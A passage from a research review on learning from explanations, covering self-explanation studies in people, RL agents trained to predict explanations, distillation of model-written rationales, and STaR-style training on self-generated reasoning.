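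*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) presents a meta-analysis that Bisra and colleagues first published in 2018. It combines 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to self-explain and learners who were not, with 5,917 participants in all. On average, prompted learners scored higher by 0.55 times the typical spread of scores within a group (g = 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner would do better than about 71% of unprompted learners.

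The size of the effect depends on what the unprompted learners did instead.

| What the comparison group received | Comparisons | g |
|---|---|---|
| No additional explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| A ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| A mixture of these | 15 | 0.46 |

Learners who produced explanations did better than learners who received them, so the benefit doesn't come only from the information in the explanation. The type of prompt also mattered. Prompts to define or elaborate a concept had an average effect of 0.87, while prompts to explain one's own planning or performance had an effect of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

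Study time remains a problem throughout this literature, since 47 of the 69 comparisons didn't report it for each group. The effect was 0.72 where the prompted group took longer and 0.41 where both groups took equally long, but only five comparisons had equal times and the difference could be chance. Bisra also describes a study of elementary school mathematics in which the comparison group spent the extra time on practice problems and did about as well as the pupils who explained.

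It is less clear whether explaining helps with generalization in particular. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) interprets the earlier research as showing that explaining helps most on problems that go beyond the material studied. Bisra expected the same pattern but didn't find it. The effect was 0.53 on tests of transfer and 0.45 on tests of problem solving, and the differences between types of test could be due to chance. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, including tests of transfer, but much more limited evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay.

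### Explaining as a search for broad patterns

Williams and Lombrozo proposed that explaining helps because a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern, so people who try to explain something look for such a pattern. They tested this with pictures of eight robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape gave the right answer for 75% of the robots. A less obvious rule, that glorps had pointy feet and drents flat feet, worked for all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, so nobody could find this rule by matching shapes.

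In the first experiment, 75 people explained why each robot might belong to its category and 75 described each robot. Afterwards, 26 of the explainers reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the describers. Most describers who found a rule found the one based on body shape. The describers had mentioned feet more often than the explainers, so paying attention to the feet was not enough to find the foot rule. Explainers also did better on new robots with unfamiliar foot shapes, but describers were better at remembering which robots they had studied, at least among those that fit the body-shape rule.

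Describing might have interfered with finding the rule, so the second experiment compared explaining with thinking aloud. Participants were also told in advance that they would have to categorize robots later. The foot rule came up in the reports of 48 of 120 explainers and 16 of 120 people who thought aloud. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* separates thinking of a hypothesis from judging it against the evidence, and finds that explaining helps people think of hypotheses.

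Searching for patterns can also impair learning. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), people learned which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Most vehicles had a feature that suited their category's climate, such as heavy insulation for Daxes and use on safaris for Kezes. Each vehicle also had its own colour. In the misleading version of the task, two of the ten vehicles had a feature that suited the wrong climate, and these exceptions changed from round to round, so people could get every vehicle right only by memorizing the colours. After up to 15 rounds, 52% of the people who explained had never classified all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud.

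A second experiment used descriptions of people who donated to charity often or rarely. Again, explaining increased errors when the patterns had exceptions, mainly on the exceptions themselves. These extra errors persisted into the fifth and final round even though participants saw the correct answer every time.

People who explain seem to want a rule without exceptions, even when they can predict without one. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. The direction of the snout predicted the diet perfectly. Habitat predicted it for six of the eight creatures. In one version of the task, the two exceptions were green newborns, so anyone who noticed this could predict every diet from habitat and colour. People who explained were still more likely than others to find the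 snout rule. The evidence is not strong, because the effect was not significant for the newborn version alone in the first experiment and was borderline across both versions in the second.

If the finding holds, explaining pushes people to look for a simpler rule, and training a network on labels has no equivalent effect. Once a network has learned "habitat, except for newborns", its label loss is near zero, and lowering it further doesn't require a simpler rule. People already prefer simple and general explanations, but there is no obvious reason why a network trained to reproduce explanations would too, so the general rule probably has to be in the explanations it learns from.

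### An agent with an explanation head

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) put the relevant rule into the explanations. They trained agents with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The agents had to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. The objects varied in colour, texture, position and either shape or size, and one object was unique in one of these properties. Reaching or grabbing that object earned a reward of 1, and any other choice earned nothing.

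Suppose one object is green and the other three are purple. The irrelevant properties come in pairs, so there might be two pentagons and two triangles. An agent that has seen only three of the objects will find a shape that appears once, but it can't yet tell whether that object is the odd one out, so it has to compare all four objects on every property. This is harder in the 3D version, where the agent sees the room in first person and often has to compare objects from memory.

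During training, the environment generated two types of explanation. A property explanation came when the agent was next to an object, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A reward explanation came after the agent chose an object, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the reward explanation listed the properties that the chosen object shared with others.

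The agent never read these sentences. It had to predict them, using an explanation head of the kind described at the beginning of this report. A visual network processed each image and passed the result to a memory, and several output heads used the contents of the memory. One head chose actions, another estimated future reward, and a third generated the explanation word by word. In the 2D version, a further head reconstructed the image. The loss there was

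L = L_reward + L_image + 0.033·L_explanation

where L_reward covers the heads that choose actions and estimate reward. Lampinen and colleagues chose the small weight so that the explanation term would be about as large as the reward terms early in training. Explanation was purely an auxiliary objective, with no role at test time.

| Version | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
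| 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |

An agent choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the 3D agents without explanations had learned almost nothing. In 2D, the agents without explanations had learned a shortcut. They solved the task when the odd object differed in position, and sometimes when it differed in colour, but hardly ever when it differed in shape or texture. The agents with explanations learned all four properties.

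Lampinen and colleagues then made the task easier by letting only two properties matter. When these were position and colour, agents learned equally fast with and without explanations. When they were shape and texture, agents learned much faster with explanations, but those without them also made some progress. They had made none when position and colour were also available. Part of the benefit of explanations therefore comes from keeping agents from settling for the easy properties.

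### Choosing between rules that fit equally well

In the tasks so far, the reward favoured the correct rule, and explanations helped the agent find it. In another experiment, following any of three rules earned the same reward.

In every training room, three objects had the same colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differed from them in all three. An agent could earn every reward by looking for the unique colour, shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three other groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The rewards were the same for all four groups.

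The test rooms separated the three properties. One object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique property. The agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

| Property | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents whose explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

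Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest of the three properties. With explanations, they followed the named property in more than 85% of tests, although the reward did not favour it. This is out-of-distribution generalization, because no training room had separated the properties.

The result is relevant to Elton's objection that two heads on a shared body need not have anything to do with each other. The loss did not require the action head to use the explained property, yet it usually did. In the basic 2D task, the agents learned to predict explanations much earlier than they learned to find the odd one out. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that by the time the action head is learning its rule, the memory probably already represents shape in a form that is easy to use. Networks tend to use whatever feature is easiest, so on this account explanations influence the action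 head by changing which feature that is.

The explanations could do this only because their words varied independently of the other properties. An object that was unique in shape was always unique in colour too, but a triangle could be red in one room and blue in the next, so predicting the word "triangle" required information about shape. The parity puzzle with two matching bits had no such variation.

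In Hase and Bansal's counting task, the network received explanations as inputs, and these failed to help it separate two such rules. Lampinen's agents had to predict the explanations from what they saw, which tied the words to visible features. This is a likely reason for the different results, but the experiments also differ in many other ways.

None of the three properties was the right one in this experiment. The agents adopted whichever property the researchers mentioned, so explanations naming a misleading property would probably have influenced them just as much.

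### Learning to test causes

In the most demanding task, the agent had to find out for itself which one property (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. That property stayed the same throughout each four-trial episode. In the last trial, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the correct choice earned a reward of 10.

The agent could experiment in the first three trials. No object was unique at the start, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial. In easy episodes, all the objects were alike, so the agent could turn one of them red and then pick it up. A reward of 1 meant that colour was the property that mattered. If there was no reward, the agent could try shape or texture next. In hard episodes, two objects shared each colour, shape or texture. If two objects were red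 and two were blue, changing a red object to blue made the other red object unique, so the agent had to change one object and pick up a different one.

Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 96.9% of the time in easy episodes and 90.5% in hard ones. Agents trained without explanations scored about 24% in both, no better than chance.

In this task, reward explanations also named the property that mattered in the current episode, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape". Training an agent to predict the word "shape" encouraged it to keep track of what its earlier experiments had revealed, which it needed for the last trial. On the hard episodes, agents trained on property explanations alone learned nothing. Agents trained on reward explanations alone learned something, but only those trained on both types fully mastered these episodes in the available training time. In the 3D room,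 however, property explanations were more useful than reward explanations, perhaps because they taught the agent what to remember about each object.

### Which part of the explanation helps

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered, as Shrestha and colleagues did with random importance scores. They trained agents on explanations drawn at random from all possible ones, regardless of what was in the room. These explanations did not help in any task, so having to predict structured text was not enough to improve the agents.

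Lampinen and colleagues also tried explanations that fit the room but not the agent's behaviour. On about 10% of steps, the agent had to predict a random explanation that could have occurred in that room. In the basic 2D task, these agents eventually did about as well as those with normal explanations, but they learned much more slowly. In the task with the magic wand, they did not learn at all. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should depend on what the agent does. But this control also changed when and how often explanations arrived, which may account for part of the difference.

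Giving the agent explanations as inputs did not help either. An agent that received each explanation and also had to predict it did worse than one that only had to predict it, presumably because it could copy the text without learning anything about the objects. Bisra's comparison with ready-made explanations suggests that people also learn more from producing explanations than from reading them, although they still learn something from reading them.

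Two further controls tested whether any additional training signal could replace explanations. The first was image reconstruction, which requires the agent to represent everything in view, far more information than a sentence contains. All the main 2D agents had this objective, including those that failed without explanations. Agents with explanations did well even when the researchers removed it. In the second control, half of the episodes were simpler tasks that taught the properties directly, such as choosing the red object when the instruction was "red". This barely sped up learning of the odd-one-out task.

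The experiments had no control in which agents received the same information in a form other than sentences. A reward explanation names the relevant property, while the reward only records whether the choice was right. A bare label such as "texture" might have worked equally well, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could serve the same purpose. That would fit the gains that Koh and colleagues got from predicting expert concepts. The experiments are strong evidence that predicting the relevant features helps, but they don't show that the predictions have to be in words.

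### Conditions that favoured the agents

The environment generated every explanation from its own record of the room, so the explanations were always correct and well timed, and they followed a few fixed sentence patterns. Lampinen and colleagues did not test explanations with errors or gaps. The explanations also responded to each agent's choices, unlike those in e-SNLI, and the agents started with no knowledge of language or objects. These two factors may help explain why the agents gained so much while most language benchmarks showed no gain.

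Each condition had only two to five training runs. This matters little for the main results, because agents with and without explanations differed by at least 29 percentage points, while scores within each group typically varied by one or two points between runs. Comparisons between types of explanation are less certain, because several are based on two or three runs. All the tasks were also variations on finding the odd one out, which suits short explanations unusually well.

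In an earlier study, Tulli and colleagues (2020) found that explanations did not benefit reinforcement learning in a simple symbolic environment. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that those explanations did not refer to the task's abstract structure. They propose using human annotation or descriptions from large pretrained models in settings where no program can generate explanations. In follow-up work, they found that representations from models trained on images and captions helped agents explore. Such models can often name the objects in a scene but may not identify which property earns the reward. The agents with the magic wand could not learn the hard episodes without that information.

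## Ablation studies of rationales written by larger models

Large language models can write rationales for tasks where no program can generate them, and they cost far less than crowdworkers. By 2023, several groups were training small models on a large model's rationales, often with better results than training on labels alone. Researchers can also easily run ablations by shuffling, cutting or swapping the rationales and checking whether the small models still improve.

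### Labels and rationales as separate tasks

The teacher in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and the smallest student was a T5 model with 220 million. Given about ten worked examples, PaLM wrote a rationale for every training question. The student was then trained to write the label and the rationale as two separate tasks, with a prefix indicating which one to write. The loss was again a weighted sum of a label term and a rationale term. Because the student generates the label and the rationale separately, it can answer new questions without writing a rationale.

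The table compares this with two alternatives. ANLI is a set of inference problems that people wrote to make existing models fail, and SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| What the student learned to write | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale, then label, in one text | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Label and rationale as separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

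Training a model to predict labels and generate rationales as separate tasks, with an eighth of the e-SNLI training examples, beat label-only training on all of them. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on 80% of the ANLI examples outperformed PaLM itself, which had only the worked examples in its prompt to learn from.

Training the student to write the rationale and answer as a single text did little better than training on labels alone, for at least two possible reasons. The student has to write a rationale before it can answer, so a bad rationale can lead to a wrong answer, and the many words of the rationale dominate the loss. These experiments don't separate the two effects, and they include no scrambled rationales.

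### Before or after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, varied the position of the rationale and its content separately. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, has seven billion parameters, and the three students (the largest GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) have between one and three billion each. All the questions were multiple choice, with five options in CommonsenseQA, four in OpenBookQA (elementary science) and two in QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities). One QuaRel question asks who can probably pitch a baseball faster, a nerd or a bodybuilder, and the teacher's rationale is that "bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds".

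Wadhwa and colleagues trained some student models to write the rationale before the answer and others to write it after. They then repeated the training with the words of each rationale shuffled.

| Questions and student | Labels only | Rationale first | Rationale last | Shuffled, first | Shuffled, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 34.6% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, Phi-1.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 19.4% | 72.2% |
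| CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 70.6% | 72.6% | 25.8% | 71.1% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-2 | 60.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 41.6% | 70.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Phi-1.5 | 56.8% | 63.5% | 72.5% | 38.8% | 69.5% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma-2B | 58.2% | 65.9% | 68.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% |
| QuaRel, GPT-2 | 59.1% | 66.3% | 71.0% | 32.9% | 70.6% |
| QuaRel, Phi-1.5 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 45.3% | 81.0% |
| QuaRel, Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.9% | 78.2% | 20.5% | 76.5% |

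The results for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA are typical. Adding rationales to label-only training raised accuracy from 63.1% to 67.2% when they came before the label and to 70.9% when they came after it. Shuffling the rationales lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points when they came after the label. When they came before it, accuracy fell to 34.6%, far below the label-only result.

A rationale that follows the answer can't affect it at test time, so the gain from putting rationales last must come from how training on them changed the student's parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated from GPT-2's activations at each layer which answer it would give, using questions that all versions of the model got right. After training with rationales last, the correct answer usually had a probability above 60% by layer 32 of 48, compared with layer 44 after training on labels alone.

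The results are a poor test of whether reasoning *before* answering helps. The teacher saw the correct answer, and the sample rationales in its prompt begin with words like "The answer is B because". A student trained on such texts gives its answer almost immediately, whether the rationale comes before or after the final answer. If the rationale comes first, the student must write the rest of it before repeating the answer, which creates more opportunities for error.

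Accuracy probably also collapsed with shuffled rationales placed before the answer because the students often failed to finish the task. All three scored below 50% on QuaRel, where guessing would give 50%, so they must often have given no usable answer. In a related test, Wadhwa and colleagues masked most words of the rationales, and students that wrote the rationale first often produced mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

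### Which words are needed

When the rationale came last, shuffling its words lowered accuracy in all nine rows, but only by 1.2 points on average. Unshuffled rationales raised accuracy by 8.3 points on average, so little of that gain came from word order. Neither option in the baseball question mentions strength, so to predict the word "strength", the student has to connect bodybuilders with throwing, wherever the word appears in the rationale.

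Random masking gave a similar result. Rationales placed last still helped with up to about 60% of their words masked. Beyond that, the students did about as well as with labels only. When the rationales came first, accuracy fell rapidly once 40% of their words were masked.

Wadhwa and colleagues then looked for the words that mattered most, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a network's output. They kept 15 of the roughly 36 tokens in a typical rationale. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA with these fragments after the answer and 71.2% with the fragments shuffled, matching its score with the full rationales.

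Words that people marked as important were less useful, perhaps because people marked fewer words. On QuaRel, they raised GPT-2's accuracy from 59.1% to 67.1%, while full rationales raised it to 71.0%. The 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer barely helped, and GPT-2 scored 63.8% with them on CommonsenseQA. So related vocabulary is not enough, and the useful words are those that link the question to the answer.

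A final control tested whether the students only needed more computation. GPT-2 learned to write a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before its answer. This raised accuracy, sometimes substantially, but the gain levelled off at about 11 tokens and never exceeded the gain from real rationales.

In these experiments, rationales written after the answer improved learning, most likely by giving the students extra information about which concepts matter. The rationales did not have to be coherent arguments to help. Wadhwa and colleagues tested only small students on English multiple-choice questions, most of which require one or two pieces of everyday knowledge, and did not test problems with long derivations.

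### How much random words help

If most of the benefit comes from words, some of it might not depend on which words they are. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. Larger and similar-sized models supplied the ratings and explanations. Training with explanations gave a lower test loss than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

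Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the squared error of the naturalness ratings, averaged over their seven test sets.

| Text that accompanied the rating in training | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
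| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Random dictionary words gave about a fifth of the improvement that real explanations gave, and words from explanations of the same rating gave about half. Shah and colleagues attribute the effect of random words to regularization, as in the image experiments where random importance scores worked as well as human ones. Here, though, real explanations clearly worked best. The other half of their improvement could come from words that fit the particular conversation or from word order, but the study did not test this by shuffling the words within each explanation.

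The benefit mostly carried over to other kinds of conversation. When Shah and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested its naturalness ratings on another, explanations lowered the error in 27 of 30 pairings. For example, explanations cut the error from 0.0385 to 0.0162 for a model trained on film dialogue and tested on questions about Amazon products.

### Making the student use its rationale

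None of this makes the student's answer depend on its rationale. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained for that dependence directly. They first read 100 rationales from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and judged that 42% added no new information and 37% did not justify the answer. A student could learn from such examples that rationales and answers are largely unrelated.

SCOTT has two remedies. When the teacher writes a rationale, the system favours words that become more likely when the teacher is given the correct answer instead of a wrong one. This discourages sentences that would fit any answer. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student learns to give the wrong answer when it receives one. For example, if the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the student must answer "no" after a rationale about back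 strain and "yes" after a rationale for the opposite answer, so it can't succeed by using the question alone.

On four sets of knowledge questions, a T5 student with three billion parameters gave more faithful rationales after this training, but was only about as accurate as other distilled students. Students trained on human-written rationales were slightly more accurate, but their answers depended little on the rationales they generated. Randomly replacing half the words in those rationales lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by as little as 1.1 points. Larger students were also more accurate and less faithful. For this type of question, then, making answers depend on the rationale does not improve accuracy, but it does make correcting a rationale more likely to correct the answer, as with the expert concepts of Koh and colleagues.

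Distillation doesn't always teach a student model to answer first and justify later. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured how likely a model was to choose its eventual answer before it had written any reasoning. Distillation on medical chains of thought lowered that probability from 0.75 to 0.64, whereas simple rationalization would have raised it.

### Problems that need a derivation

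In mathematics, how the teacher produces its reasoning can matter a great deal. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, write two chains of thought for each of 935 problems. For one, they gave the model only the problem. For the other, they also gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains that ended in the right answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set.

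| Test | Chains written without the answer | Chains written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME (olympiad qualifiers) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the first set of chains preserved its ability and training on the second damaged it. The second set lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the hardest problems but didn't lower it on the easiest. The length of the chains doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy was still 95.0% when the first set was cut to the length of the second.

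The harmful chains tend to state the answer early and then argue towards it. In one run, a copy trained only on chains that gave the answer in their first fifth scored 64.2%. After Lee and colleagues deleted the line that first stated the answer from each chain, the score was 88.8%. Asking the model to derive the solution before stating the answer also recovered much of the loss, even with the answer visible. The penalty was still about seven points when a 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's chains.

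In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, the teacher model was also given the answers, yet its rationales still helped. This is probably because a student model can pick a multiple-choice option without deriving it, but has to produce the answer to a hard maths problem itself. This explanation fits the theorems' condition that the chain must come from a process that finds the answer. Lee and colleagues found no penalty when they tested their maths-trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. But those models had not been trained on rationales for such questions, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to those tests.

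Correct steps can be useful without fluent sentences around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained models on multiplication and on dynamic programming, which builds each result from the results of smaller problems. Removing everything from the chains except numbers and symbols made little difference. In these tasks, the chain mainly stores intermediate values that later steps use. In the argumentation problems of Li, Fang and colleagues, however, the reasons for each step improved accuracy on larger problems.

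### Steps from the wrong maze

A maze experiment seems to contradict the idea that steps must be correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists every cell the algorithm considers and that cell's estimated distance from the goal. In one version of the training data, each maze was paired with the trace of a different maze. These swapped traces look normal but contain no information about the maze they are paired with.

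The researchers trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained model with eight billion. The table shows how often each found a valid path through mazes like those in training, mazes with long corridors, and caves with open chambers and loops.

| Written before the path | From scratch: similar | From scratch: corridors | From scratch: caves | Pretrained: similar | Pretrained: corridors | Pretrained: caves |
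|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

For the network trained from scratch, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and both worked far better than no trace. In another experiment, where the training grids had randomly scattered walls, swapped traces beat correct ones by 89.1% to 56.2% on similar grids. A second run gave much the same result.

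Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the steps' usefulness does not come from their meaning, and suggest that consistency matters more. Accuracy was lower when only some of the traces were swapped than when all or none were. Consistency could also explain why shuffled rationales did so badly in first position, since a swapped trace still follows a regular format that a model can learn to write, while a shuffled sentence has no predictable order. Correct traces also have a disadvantage, because mistakes in a model's own trace can mislead it if it relies on the trace, whereas a model trained on irrelevant traces has learned to find the path without them.

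The pretrained model gives less support for this conclusion. Swapped traces were slightly worse than none on the first two kinds of maze and much worse on caves, so any help they give a new network had disappeared. Correct traces raised accuracy on corridor mazes by 21 points but lowered it on caves. Meaningless steps may therefore help a small network learn a format or use extra computation, without being a good substitute for real steps in a model that can already do both.

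### Students that already reason well

Most of the gains reported in this literature are relative to a student trained on labels alone. A developer also needs to know whether the student is better than it was before this training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) makes that comparison for Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training on a teacher's chains of thought made most of the students worse on five mathematics benchmarks. These students had already learned to reason from much larger collections of data, and the new chains may have overwritten some of that ability.

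Distillation did help on most of 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard language and logic puzzles. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose tasks on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average, so the students had a lot to learn. They also examined the "capacity gap", the finding that a small student sometimes learns less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one. The gap appeared on some tasks but not others. When two teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger one produced equally good or better students, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more training examples.

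### Learning to criticize an answer

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to critique a proposed solution, whereas the rationales discussed so far all defend an answer. The input is a question with a proposed solution, which is often wrong. The target is a critique by OpenAI's GPT-4o that points out errors or confirms that the solution is correct, and the loss covers only this critique. At test time the model answers the question directly, so critique is only an auxiliary objective.

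The researchers used 50,000 questions from an online collection and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8% |
| Original solutions | 35.1% |
| Original solutions that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |

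On two other models with seven billion parameters, critiques beat the best alternative by 3.5 and 10.4 points. Longer training texts don't explain the advantage, because critiques about as long as ordinary solutions still gave 55.2%. Critiques helped even though about 20% of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand contained mistakes.

Critiques may help because they show where a solution goes wrong, which a correct solution doesn't. But a critique can also contain a worked correction, and the study did not shuffle the critiques or pair them with the wrong questions, so we can't tell whether the benefit comes from the judgments or from the mathematics in them. The trained models did not judge their own work reliably, and they did worse when the researchers had them critique and revise their answers at test time than when they answered directly.

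## Training models on reasoning that reaches the right answer

A model can also learn from rationales it writes itself. The developer collects questions with known answers, has the model reason about each one, and reinforces the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Because people don't have to write the explanations, this method scales to any subject where a program can check answers.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

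Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z a chain of thought. A model that reasons before answering gives the correct answer with probability

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x)·p(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every chain the model might write. The training data contain x and y but not z, so statisticians call z a hidden or latent variable. Training maximizes the logarithm of this sum, averaged over the questions.

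Suppose pens come in packs of 6 at £4 a pack, and the question is what 18 pens cost. Chain A first calculates the number of packs. The model writes it 20% of the time, and 90% of those attempts end in the correct answer. Chain B just multiplies 18 by 4. The model writes it 80% of the time, and 10% of those attempts still end in the correct answer. The overall probability of a correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

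The gradient of the logarithm is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y)·[∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

This is the gradient of ordinary training on written-out chains, with each chain weighted by p(z | x, y), its probability given that the answer is correct. The weight is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, for chain A and 31% for chain B. If training made the model write the chains in exactly these proportions and changed nothing else, the model would answer correctly 65% of the time. A second round would raise its accuracy to 86%.

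Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derive the gradient for the simpler case where the chain states the answer, so that p(y | x, z) is either 0 or 1. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) argues that treating the chain as a hidden variable is worthwhile only if modeling the answer directly is harder than either modeling the chain or modeling the answer given the chain. The theorems on chains of thought rest on much the same idea, but they assume the learner is shown the right chain, whereas here it has to find one by chance.

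Nothing in the objective checks the reasoning. Chain B keeps a weight of 31% in the first round because it sometimes gets lucky.

### STaR

There are far too many chains to sum over, so practical methods sample a few. *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. Each round has five steps.

1. GPT-J sees about ten questions with worked rationales, then writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
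2. The system keeps the rationales that led to correct answers.
3. For each question that GPT-J got wrong, the system reveals the correct answer and asks for a rationale that leads to it. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct.
4. The system deletes the hint, so that the new example reads as if GPT-J had found the answer unaided.
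5. The original GPT-J trains on both sets of rationales, and the trained model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 "rationalization", though the justification comes before the answer in the training text. Without this step, learning stops once the model fails on every remaining question, since failures contribute no examples. Using the hint, the model can generate chains that resemble samples from p(z | x, y) with little compute.

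| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It had little chance to help on GSM8K because it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. Rationalization helped more when the worked examples were left out of the training text. STaR then scored 69.9% on CommonsenseQA with rationalization and 60.9% without it, which was hardly better than training on answers alone.

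Hints made the clearest difference in adding long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to get good at each length before it made progress on the next. STaR reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps reached 76.3%. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

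Lee and colleagues found that training on reasoning chains written towards a known answer badly damaged a model that was already strong at maths. Such chains did no harm in STaR, possibly because it uses them only on problems the model has failed to solve, and because GPT-J had little mathematical ability to lose.

Filtering by the answer keeps some bad reasoning, since a guess is right a fifth of the time on a five-choice question and half the time on a yes-or-no question. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more rationales, the models got worse, because more of the correct answers followed from wrong reasoning. The method also needs a model that can already reason a little, and it failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

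STaR also has a subtler bias against hard questions. It approximately maximizes expected accuracy, the average of p(y | x), whereas the hidden-variable objective averages log p(y | x). Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, the logarithm gives a question that the model solves 1% of the time a hundred times the weight that plain accuracy does. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, keeps the last successful chain for each question in memory and reuses it when a new attempt fails. It also trains the model to make unsuccessful chains less likely. On GSM8K and a set of hard language and logic puzzles, TRICE usually beat STaR, and it also beat training on human-written rationales.

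### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

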